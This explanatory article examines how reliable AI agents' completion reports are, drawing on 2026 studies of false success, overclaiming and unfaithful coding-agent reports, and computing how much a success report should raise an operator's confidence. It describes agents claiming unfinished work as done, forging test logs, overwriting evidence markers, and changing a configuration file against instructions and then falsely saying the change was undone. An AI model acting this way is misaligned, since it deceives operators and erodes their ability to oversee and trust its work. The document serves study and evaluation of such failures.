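# Can operators rely on an AI agent's report that a task is done?

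## What does an agent claim when it says a task is done?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a browser or the programming interface of a payment service. Its operator is the person or organisation that gives it the task and is responsible for the result. When the agent stops, it usually leaves a completion report, such as a closing message or a status field, saying that the task is done. Many operators read little else, and how far they can rely on the report depends first on what a word like "done" means.

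### How an agent arrives at its closing message

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the agent stops. The transcript is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

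The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". At that point the work is complete "from the agent's perspective" and control returns to the user. The loop he describes has no step that checks the message against the files on the disk, so it ends whether or not the file exists. An operator can build such a check into the harness.

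A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. After a long run, the model may therefore write its report from a condensed account of its own earlier steps.

Most runs are short enough for a person to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds from when the agent starts working to when it stops. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and in a separate post Anthropic describes autonomous coding sessions of several hours. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users may still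 be paying attention, since they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But a person can interrupt a run only while watching it, and Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and, when they return, use the agent's report to decide what to review and what to accept. Sometimes the reader is another agent. When work spans several sessions, an agent that starts afresh depends on the records its predecessor left, and an error in those records can affect everything it does next.

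### The report, the transcript and the end state

In a hypothetical case, a shop tells an agent to refund a customer's order and email the customer about it. A few minutes later, the agent replies, "All handled."

An agent's report that a task is done is true only if at least five basic conditions hold. The wording of the report can be the same even when any one of them fails.

| What must hold | One way it could fail | What the transcript would contain |
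|---|---|---|
| The refund is for the right order | The customer has two recent orders and the agent picks the older one | The number of the older order |
| The amount is right | The agent refunds the goods and leaves out the shipping charge | The amount without shipping |
| There is only one refund | The first request times out, the agent tries again, and both go through | One error, then one success |
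| The payment service accepts the refund | The service takes the request and rejects it an hour later | A successful request |
| The email goes to the right address | The agent takes an outdated address from an old customer file | A sent email, with the outdated address |

A careful reader of the transcript who knew the order could catch the wrong order number or the missing shipping charge. The double refund and the late rejection are harder to catch because the evidence is in the payment service's records and never passed through the agent. Those records are part of the end state, which is the condition of the files, databases, pages or objects after the agent stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls this the "outcome". In its example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether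 the reservation exists in the database.

An agent's report, the transcript and the end state can disagree, sometimes subtly. In one real coding session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". The transcript confirmed every step. But the user wanted the agent to update an existing pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), and that request tracked a branch in a different repository, so the push did not update it.

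Checking the end state can also miss what happened during a task. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments (2026)* describes a trap in which a file has the same name as a software module that a program expects to load, so ordinary work can run the wrong code. In one trial, the agent reported that this file had never run, but an independent audit log recorded 19 executions. In other trials, agents deleted or overwrote the marker that the code left behind, so the final state of the workspace no longer showed what had happened. Checking a claim about an event, such as "I sent only one refund request", may therefore require a log that the agent does not write and cannot edit.

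### Names for the disagreements

Researchers have given these mismatches different names, and the names depend on which two things they compare.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares the agent's report with the end state. In his airline example, an agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either. Advani calls this false success, meaning a completion report that the end state contradicts. In an honest failure, the agent does not finish the task and says so, for instance by transferring the customer to a human. He sorted the closing messages of failed customer-service runs by their wording, with a third, ambiguous group for messages that contained both kinds of language or neither.

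*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's report with its transcript. An overclaim is a report of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. If the report neither mentions nor expressly denies the gap, that is an omission. An agent that reads half the files and says so has committed neither. The quality of the work is not part of the definition. Overclaiming also differs from hallucination, the general term for false output from language models, in how it is identified. Researchers check for hallucination against the input or knowledge of the world, and the evidence of an overclaim is in the agent's own tool records.

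False success and overclaiming can occur separately. Suppose the refund agent also says it checked the email address against the order, but it never opened the order's contact details. If the address happens to be right, the agent has overclaimed even though the end state is correct. Now suppose the payment service confirms the refund but rejects it an hour later. "All handled" is then a false success, although everything in the transcript supports it. An auditor therefore needs both the transcript, to catch the invented check, and the database, to catch the rejected payment.

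Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, put a related idea in formal terms. Let *x* be the instruction, *τ* the transcript and *R* the report. They define two judgements, each either 0 or 1. The value of φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) is 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The value of φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when

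φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) < φ_report(*x*, *R*),

which can happen only when the transcript does not support completion and the report claims it. When the two values agree, the report is faithful, so an honest failure (0 and 0) passes just as a real success (1 and 1) does. Disclosure matters here. An agent that cannot open the required file and works from a substitute remains faithful if it clearly tells the user so. Xu and colleagues leave aside the reverse case, in which an agent finishes the work and does not claim it.

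A report on a finished task can still get a number or a cause wrong, so Yang and colleagues judge each claim separately instead of giving the whole report one judgement. In one of their sessions, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the pending total had gone from 6 to 14. The files existed, but the correct total was 10.

They also separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence, and the latter are unsupported in the strict sense. One agent, working on a silent audio player, told its user that a particular function produces a silent stream, but nothing it had observed isolated that function as the cause. The explanation might still have been correct. *AgentSWE (2026)*, a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, however, counts a completion report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. A count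 under that definition will be lower than one that includes claims nobody can confirm.

None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. Xu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as a mismatch between report and transcript, and say they do not treat it as evidence of deliberate deception. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading", but they test only whether the agent did the work it reported and whether it disclosed the gap. Auditors can apply these definitions because they can compare a message with a database, while they have no comparable way to inspect a motive. Because the definitions leave out intent, a count of false successes combines careless reports with any deliberately deceptive ones.

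### Signs of care and tests of fact

If an operator asks for more detail than "All handled.", the agent could return a ticked list (order found, refund issued, customer emailed), a note reading "received and handled", or a status field set to "success". These are still statements by the same agent, though they look more careful, and every failure in the table above can occur even when every item is ticked.

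Lists of this kind are a normal part of agent software. Codex includes a tool for the model to update its own plan, and a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a set-up that turns a broad request, such as building a clone of Slack, into a feature list stored in a file. Such a list helps an agent resume work where it left off. If the agent itself marks an item as finished, that mark is a claim by the agent, just like a sentence in its report.

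A status field can carry even less information. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in personal apps, agents can finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Advani found that two of the four agent designs he looked at always wrote "success" on completion, whatever the result. He excluded them because the field didn't show how the agent assessed its own work. In *CodeActionBench (2026)*, which tests agents on robot manipulation, the agent ends a run with a call that contains a written report and a claim of success or failure. A separate verifier, whose verdict the agent cannot see, decides whether the robot did the task. Some runs hit a budget limit before the agent makes a claim, and *CodeActionBench* treats those claims as missing rather than wrong.

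An agent can also do real work that looks careful but doesn't test anything. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that wrote a solution and then reviewed it by rereading it, without running it. Developers made several changes to the harness at once, including a required verification pass before the agent could declare itself done. The same model's score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5, but because the changes were made together, the whole gain can't be credited to the verification pass. In another case, from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files, but not whether it had found errors. The agent reported "All clean," and later validation found a formatting error.

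A test of the refund has to start with the payment service's ledger and the mail system's log. Anthropic outlines how a developer might grade a support agent on such a task. A language model rates whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, and a separate check of the end state looks for a processed refund. An agent could get full marks for its explanation even if no refund was processed.

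The shop therefore has to judge how much more likely the five facts are to be true now that the agent has written "All handled", and how much to spend on checking them itself.

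## How often is a report of success false?

The shop that reads "All handled" has to check some refunds itself to know how often its agent is wrong. Researchers can measure this on benchmarks, sets of test tasks with a known correct end state. They let an agent run, record whether it reports success, and compare that report with the database, website or object it left behind. On one set of tasks, agents reported success in 3% of the runs they failed, and on another an agent did so in 90%. Some of that gap comes from differences between the agents and tasks, but published figures also use different denominators, so an operator has to convert them before using them to judge a report.

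### Customer service and personal apps

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's program checks whether the final records match the ones each task requires. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

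He then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for two sets of phrases. He counted wording such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set" as a claim of completion. He counted "I cannot", a transfer to a human or the question "shall I proceed" as an admission that the task was unfinished. He classified messages with only claims as false successes, those with only admissions as honest failures, and the rest as ambiguous.

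Sorting messages by these phrases is crude. "Has been" counts as a claim whatever follows it, and "I am sorry" counts as an admission, so "I am sorry for the wait, your refund has been processed" would be sorted as ambiguous. Still, a human reader who checked 200 of the labelled runs agreed with the label in 91.5% of them, and thought the message was ambiguous in most of the rest. The check left out messages already sorted as ambiguous, so nobody knows how many of those a customer would read as a claim.

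| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs, pooled across models that differed widely. Across all three types of task, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The false claims are also hard to spot from the transcript, since the language models that Advani used to judge the runs did only modestly better than guessing.

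Telecom stands out from the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can check the result. Advani hypothesizes that agents report honestly when someone else can check, but he warns against reading this as cause and effect. He had only one such set of tasks, with just 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than who can check. For example, telecom tasks include device troubleshooting, and an agent may find it easier to notice that a phone still doesn't work than that a refund is missing.

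Advani's second set of runs comes from the personal-app tasks of AppWorld. These runs don't require interpreting phrases, because the agent writes a status to report its result and a program separately tests whether it did the task. The runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out the two agent designs that always write "success" and every run that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%, the agent had written "success".

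Including the two excluded designs would have raised the figure, and counting the excluded failed runs without a status as runs without a claim would have lowered it. The 75.8% therefore applies to agents that could write "fail" and that wrote a status.

Agents claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the lowest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, compared with 70.1% at the highest. The rate also varied by app, from 65.2% for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order, while many Spotify tasks mostly involve reading.

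### Browser tasks with a planted fault

Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether an agent could have noticed that it had failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) designed tasks where the agent could notice. They built seven websites, including an email service, a shop and a stockbroker, and wrote 519 tasks for them. Each agent did every task twice, once on the normal site and once on a version with a fault, such as a near-identical decoy product, a temporary server error or a false confirmation. Every fault had to leave evidence that the agent could find, and a competent user had to be able to get around it. A program scored each run by checking the final records on the server.

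The agents had instructions to verify the task before sending the final message, and they had a separate action for reporting that a task was impossible. Yet four of the six agents that read pages as text ended 99–100% of the faulty runs by declaring the run finished. Between 54% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 85% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the runs that ended this way had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those had failed.

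One task was to return an item to the shop. When Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, the researchers' software intercepted the request before it reached the shop's records. The software sent back a forged response with the code 200, which web servers use to indicate success. The agent declared the run finished at its fifth step and never opened the order to check whether its status had changed. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

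The same model saw more signs of failure in a stockbroking task, where it had to sell one holding and buy another. The first attempt to sell produced a real error, and the agent sensibly tried another route. Later responses carried the success code but listed the order as "pending", and no shares were traded. After 22 steps the agent reported that it had "Successfully sold all 92 shares" and placed both orders.

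Forged confirmations like these explain only a small part of the result. They appeared in 504 of the six agents' 3,114 faulty runs, and 70% of those 504 runs failed. The failure rate across all faulty runs was almost as high, at 67%, so agents also declared runs finished after encountering decoys, errors and out-of-date pages.

The 54–85% may include runs in which the agent did not claim success, because the finishing action also carries the agent's last message, which could admit a problem. Yin and colleagues therefore do not treat the action itself as a claim of success. Among runs that ended this way with a required change missing, about three quarters had a word such as "success" or "submitted" in the agent's last recorded reasoning. In 18% of the failures they classified for the text-reading agents, the agent had made every required change but had also altered something it should have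 left alone.

It is also not a rate to expect on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose the faults to cause trouble. On a subset of 140 tasks, human participants passed 76.4% at the first attempt on the normal sites and 66.4% on the faulty ones. The agents' pass rates over the full set fell by 18 to 28 percentage points.

### From a false-report rate to the chance that the task is done

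An operator with a report in hand wants to know how likely it is that the agent did the task. Three numbers determine this:

- *s* is the share of all runs in which the agent does the task.
- *a* is the share of those successes that the agent reports as success.
- *f* is the share of failures that the agent reports as success.

Among all runs, a share *s·a* are successes reported as success, and a share (1 − *s*)·*f* are failures reported as success. The operator can't tell the two apart, so the chance that the task is done is the share of true reports among them all:

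P(done | reported done) = *s·a* / (*s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*f*).

In Advani's airline tasks, agents succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 runs, so *s* is 78%. With *f* at 45%, they also claimed success in about 177 of the 393 failures. If they reported every success (*a* = 1), an operator would receive about 1,581 reports of success, of which 1,404, or 89%, would be true. A report of success would therefore raise the operator's confidence from 78% to 89%, and about one such report in nine would be false.

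In retail, by the same calculation, a report of success raises the chance that the agent succeeded from 78% to 88%. In telecom, agents succeeded in 89% of runs and made only 15 false claims, so a report of success raises the chance to more than 99%.

Two inputs are uncertain. Advani sorted only the messages of failed runs, so *a* = 1 is an assumption, but it has little effect here. If airline agents reported only 90% of their successes, the chance that a reported task is done would be 88% instead of 89%. The other input, *f*, depends on how customers read the ambiguous messages, which matters more. If they would read all of them as claims of success, *f* becomes 62% for airline tasks, 71% for retail and 21% for telecom, and that chance falls to about 85%, 83% and 97%.

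The success rate can matter more than either. If an agent reported its failures at the same rate as the airline agents but had harder work and succeeded only 30% of the time, just 49% of its reports of success would be true. On easy work with a 95% success rate, 98% would be true. An operator who moves an agent to harder tasks should therefore trust its reports of success less, even if it admits the same share of its failures as before.

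### Reports that add nothing

The formula can also be written in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A report of success multiplies the odds that the task is done by *a*/*f*. This likelihood ratio measures how much the operator learns from the report. For the airline tasks it is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

When *f* equals *a*, the ratio is 1 and the formula becomes *s·a* / (*s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*a*), which simplifies to *s*. If an agent is as likely to report success after failing as after succeeding, its report doesn't change the probability that the task is done, however confident its wording.

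Some agents claim success almost as often when they fail as when they succeed. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent fully solved 290 and claimed success on 267 of those (92%). It also claimed success on 64 of its 71 failures (90%). A claim of success therefore raised the chance that the task was done from 80.3% to 80.7%.

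The absence of a claim of success did not reliably indicate failure either, since 23 of the 30 runs that ended without one had succeeded. In the other seven, the agent ran out of steps or the model provider's content filter stopped it. The agent never used its action for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls to the model.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a smaller, weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. It solved 32% of them, and 45% of its claims of success were true. Its claims were more informative than the stronger agent's, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 compared with 1.02. But 81% of the stronger agent's claims were true, because it usually does the task, so an operator should still trust them much more.

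In the browser study, too, four agents declared nearly every run finished, so the declaration was almost no indication of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 44.5% of all faulty tasks and 46% of those it declared finished. Claude Opus 4.7's declarations were more informative. It completed 32% of all faulty tasks but 45% of those it declared finished, because many of its failed runs stopped in some other way, for instance after it had repeated the same action many times.

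Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, show that the likelihood ratio can depend heavily on the rules for making a claim. They asked agents built on four models to design mechanical parts, such as a flange or a stepped shaft, by writing code for computer-aided design (CAD) software. A program then measured each part against the specification. In the first set-up, the agent wrote its code once and never saw the result. It claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 98 of those 153 parts (64%) were right. The success rate across all attempts was also 64%, so a part was no more likely to be right when the agent claimed to be done.

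In another set-up, the software built the part and sent the agent the part's measurements, without indicating whether they were correct. The agent could revise its code, but the harness accepted "done" only after the agent had seen measurements of its final version. Agents claimed to be done in 126 attempts and were right in 121 of them. The success rate on the task rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

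The researchers also ran a version with the same measurements but a looser rule that let an agent change its code and claim to be done in the same message. Only 68% of those claims were correct. That suggests the timing of the claim mattered more than the feedback. However, the researchers ran two of the four models under this rule three months after the main runs, one of them through a different service. Thirteen tasks are also too few to predict rates for other kinds of design work.

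An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when it has the measurements. One agent designed a bushing, a sleeve whose hole should have been 30 mm long but stopped after 15 mm. The agent noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required length, but still ended with "DONE" and a stated confidence of 0.60.

The table compares these results. The customer-service rows exclude ambiguous messages and are again based on the assumption that agents report every success. The app row covers only runs in which the agent wrote a status.

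| Tasks | Success rate (*s*) | Successes reported as success (*a*) | Failures reported as success (*f*) | Chance the task is done, given the report | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 100% (assumed) | 45% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Retail | 78% | 100% (assumed) | 47% | 88% | 2.1 |
| Telecom | 89% | 100% (assumed) | 3% | over 99% | about 30 |
| Personal apps | 24% | 100% | 76% | 29% | 1.3 |
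| Desktop (stronger agent) | 80.3% | 92% | 90% | 80.7% | 1.02 |
| CAD, no measurements | 64% | 98% | 98% | 64% | 1.0 |
| CAD, measurements before the claim | 78% | 100% | 14% | 96% | 7 |

The telecom ratio is the least certain because it is based on only 15 false claims. A few more would change the ratio considerably but barely change the chance in the column before it. Robot agents may belong near the bottom of the table. In *CodeActionBench*, their claims of success matched an independent verifier in 54 of 55 cases for one set-up and 30 of 34 for another.

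All of these figures also depend on a grading program, which can be wrong. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their own checks, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. One bracket specification could reasonably be read in two ways. The grader used one reading, and a human engineer who scored the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts used the other. The engineer passed 9 of the 13 brackets that the study had counted as false reports of success. Some reports that look false may therefore come from a disagreement about what the operator asked for.

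### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The 45% for airline tasks is the share of failed runs in which agents claimed success, not the share of success reports that were false. The second share is only about 11%, because the agents succeeded far more often than they failed.

Confusing the two rates can lead to mistakes in either direction. An operator who reads the airline figure as the chance that a report is false will trust the agent far too little. A developer who sees that 19% of the desktop agent's success claims were false might conclude that it is fairly candid about failure, but it claimed success in 90% of its failures and never reported that it had failed.

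In the app tasks, agents reported "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports were false. This means 71% of success reports were false, and agents reported success in 76% of failed runs. The two rates are close only when most runs fail.

The browser figure of 54–85% is a share of the runs that agents declared finished, so it can't be compared directly with Advani's 45% for airline agents. An operator would first have to convert the airline figure, which gives 11%. Smyth and colleagues measure overclaiming against the transcript, so their rates can't be used in the formula unless someone also checks the end state.

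The CAD study uses a different measure, the "silent-failure rate", which is the share of all attempts that produce a valid solid shape, come with a claim of success and fail at least one check. This rate was 14% for agents that never saw their part, but 36% of those agents' claims of success were false. Most of the difference comes from code that produced no valid shape. The study leaves out these failures because they are easy to see, but an operator who reads only the agent's message would not see them.

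The distinction also matters when a developer announces an improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of tasks, reports every success and claims success in 90% of its failures. About 18% of its success reports are then false. If a new version succeeds in 95% of tasks but still claims success in 90% of its failures, under 5% of its success reports are false. If the new version instead still succeeds in 80% of tasks but makes half as many false claims, the figure is about 10%. The more capable version gives the operator fewer false reports overall, but it is as likely as the original to claim success when it fails, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

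The shop doesn't know *f* for its refund agent and can't get it from any of the benchmarks, but it can still set a lower bound on the chance that a reported refund went through. If the agent reports all its successes, the worst case is that it also reports all its failures as successes. The chance that a reported refund went through then equals the agent's success rate on refunds. Until the shop has checked enough failed refunds to see how the agent reported them, it can't safely assume a higher chance.

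## What do agents misreport in everyday use?

On a benchmark, a program can compare the final records with the correct ones. In ordinary work nobody writes down the correct end state in advance, so to find false reports, researchers can look for user complaints or compare a sample of reports with the agents' transcripts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development, where some developers publish logs of their sessions.

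### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model picked out candidate episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

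The agent misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode can have more than one label, and in over a quarter of the misreporting episodes the agent also broke an instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

In one session, a developer asked the agent to go through a task again item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer's next message was an error from the program, caused by the database lacking a column the feature needed.

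The count includes an episode only if the developer noticed the problem and mentioned it in the conversation. It therefore misses cases where the developer fixed the code without comment or believed a false report. The believed reports are the more serious omission for an operator, because a developer is less likely to object to a convincing false report. Tang and colleagues also discarded many candidate episodes in which the agent seemed not to have done something, because chat logs can leave out file edits and tool calls.

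Across all types of problem, only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The share of self-corrections is low partly because the researchers' selection method rarely captured mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Some of the problems in the other 90.67% may also have been fixed, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked.

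Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of objections per developer message fell, while the share that involved misreporting rose. Agents may still have misreported less often. For example, if developers object in 10 of every 100 messages and 20% of those objections concern a false report, there are 2 such objections per 100 messages. If objections fall to 6 and the share rises to 25%, there are 1.5.

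The rise in the share is also less certain than the fall in the rate. It is statistically significant when Tang and colleagues pool all sessions, but not when they analyze agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Misreporting makes up 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. Part of the rise may therefore come from a change in which tools developers used.

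### What a sample of reports contains

Yang and colleagues measured how common unfaithful claims are, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection that also supplied some of Tang and colleagues' data. They took one report from each session where they could and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the results. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports (37.24%), of which 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

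The count includes claims that merely go further than the evidence, such as saying that a fix works when the records show only that the code compiled. The lack of a test was not enough on its own for a claim to be counted. In one session, an agent said that installing some packages had created a particular file, though it never looked for the file. That claim was not counted because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

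The 37.24% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, not the share of tasks that failed. Such a report may still be mostly right, since the records were enough to settle 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports, or nearly six per report. The true share could be higher, because a claim that the records couldn't settle never counted against a report.

Yang and colleagues say the figure describes only their sample, not all of SWE-chat. The full dataset also has limits. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published the logs in public repositories. They describe these developers as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The developers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure, in about half of their turns. Operators who object less often would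 probably catch fewer false claims.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate with a weaker test. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, they scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents on whether the description's length fit the amount of changed code, whether the agent changed the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fit the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code.

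The score doesn't test whether the code works. A description of a login fix could pass because the agent changed the login code, even if users still can't log in. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the score also missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Some mismatches may come from unfinished work. The researchers advise reviewers to look for pull requests with no changed code and for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". More than half of the 406 mismatches came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those.

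### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues used a different set of sessions to study what goes wrong in a report. They started from 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting, and kept those in which the agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after the user challenged it. They could classify 339 claims. The four shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category.

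In **overstated task success** (69.3%), the agent claims its work achieves more than it does. One developer was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and wrote, "This ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. After a restart, the developer saw the same errors. The agent had made the change it described, but the routine created no tables because it discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did.

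Most often, in 110 claims, the agent said that something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, its work didn't handle a condition that the report covered. One agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect.

In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one case, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

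**Misreported observations** (13.3%) are wrong accounts of an action, a number or the result of a check. One agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the code for the pop-up and never used it.

**Faulty technical explanations** (12.4%) give a cause or a rule that the evidence doesn't support. In one case, an agent said a message was missing because the tool doesn't print it during a trial run. The user replied with trial-run output that contained the message.

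In **misattributed evidence** (8.3%), the agent has a real result but applies it to the wrong thing. One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed its health check, but it was still running the older version, and the build with the fix hadn't started.

These shares cover only claims that a user caught and an agent admitted. Users can notice a feature that still crashes more easily than a health check that belongs to an older version, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the unfaithful claims that nobody challenges.

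After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages; the medians are three turns and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the time the agent spent responding or running tools, not the time the developer spent reading, thinking and typing.

Some of this effort would have been necessary even after an honest report. The agent that failed to update the pull request, for example, would still have had to find the right repository and send the changes there. But the user could have asked for that without first having to discover that the work was incomplete. Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although broken software could account for some of that.

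### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find descriptions of agents that hadn't handled a task as the user expected. The model found 6,623, which the researchers divided into 23 categories. The agent had misrepresented what it did in 679 of the descriptions (10.3%), which made this the fourth most common category. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The researchers had only the posts and couldn't check them against transcripts.

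Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares don't show how often each failure happens. They also used short scenarios to ask 73 experienced users whether they had experienced each kind of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants tended to rate failures as more serious when they expected them to be hard to notice, and they considered misrepresented actions both serious and hard to notice. However, only 14 to 17 participants rated each kind of failure.

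The figures from these four studies can't be ranked against one another, because each is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what? | How a case gets counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22.58% (Tang and colleagues) | Episodes in which a developer pushed back | The developer notices a problem and objects |
| 37.24% (Yang and colleagues) | Sampled work reports | Researchers compare the claims with the records |
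| 10.3% (Mittal and colleagues) | Failures described on Reddit | A user decides to post about it |
| 1.7% (Gong and colleagues) | Pull requests by agents | A score shows a mismatch between description and code |

The 22.58% and the 10.3% are shares of problems, so both would rise if agents stopped ignoring instructions, even if their reports stayed just as accurate. The 37.24% and the 1.7% are shares of reports, but they come from very different tests. None of the four is the share of failed tasks that an agent reports as successful, which an operator needs to calculate how reliable a report of success is. To measure that share, someone would have to find out which tasks failed, including those nobody complained about.

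### Individual incidents

Public bug reports contain more serious cases. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 reports about coding tools and the models behind them, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86, the agent claimed without evidence to have taken an action or investigated a problem. In 53 it forged evidence, such as a test log, and in 50 it gave false assurance about flawed or unverified work. These groups can overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The researchers label the first group "deception" based on what the agent wrote, without making any claim about its intentions.

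They rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, by contrast, the only harm to the developer in 90.5% of the episodes was wasted effort and lost trust. The likely reason for the difference is that people tend to file public reports when the damage is serious. Bug reports therefore show how much harm an agent's false report can do, but they are little help in estimating how often false reports occur.

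In one of these incidents, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. This account comes from a single user, who also reported hours of lost work.

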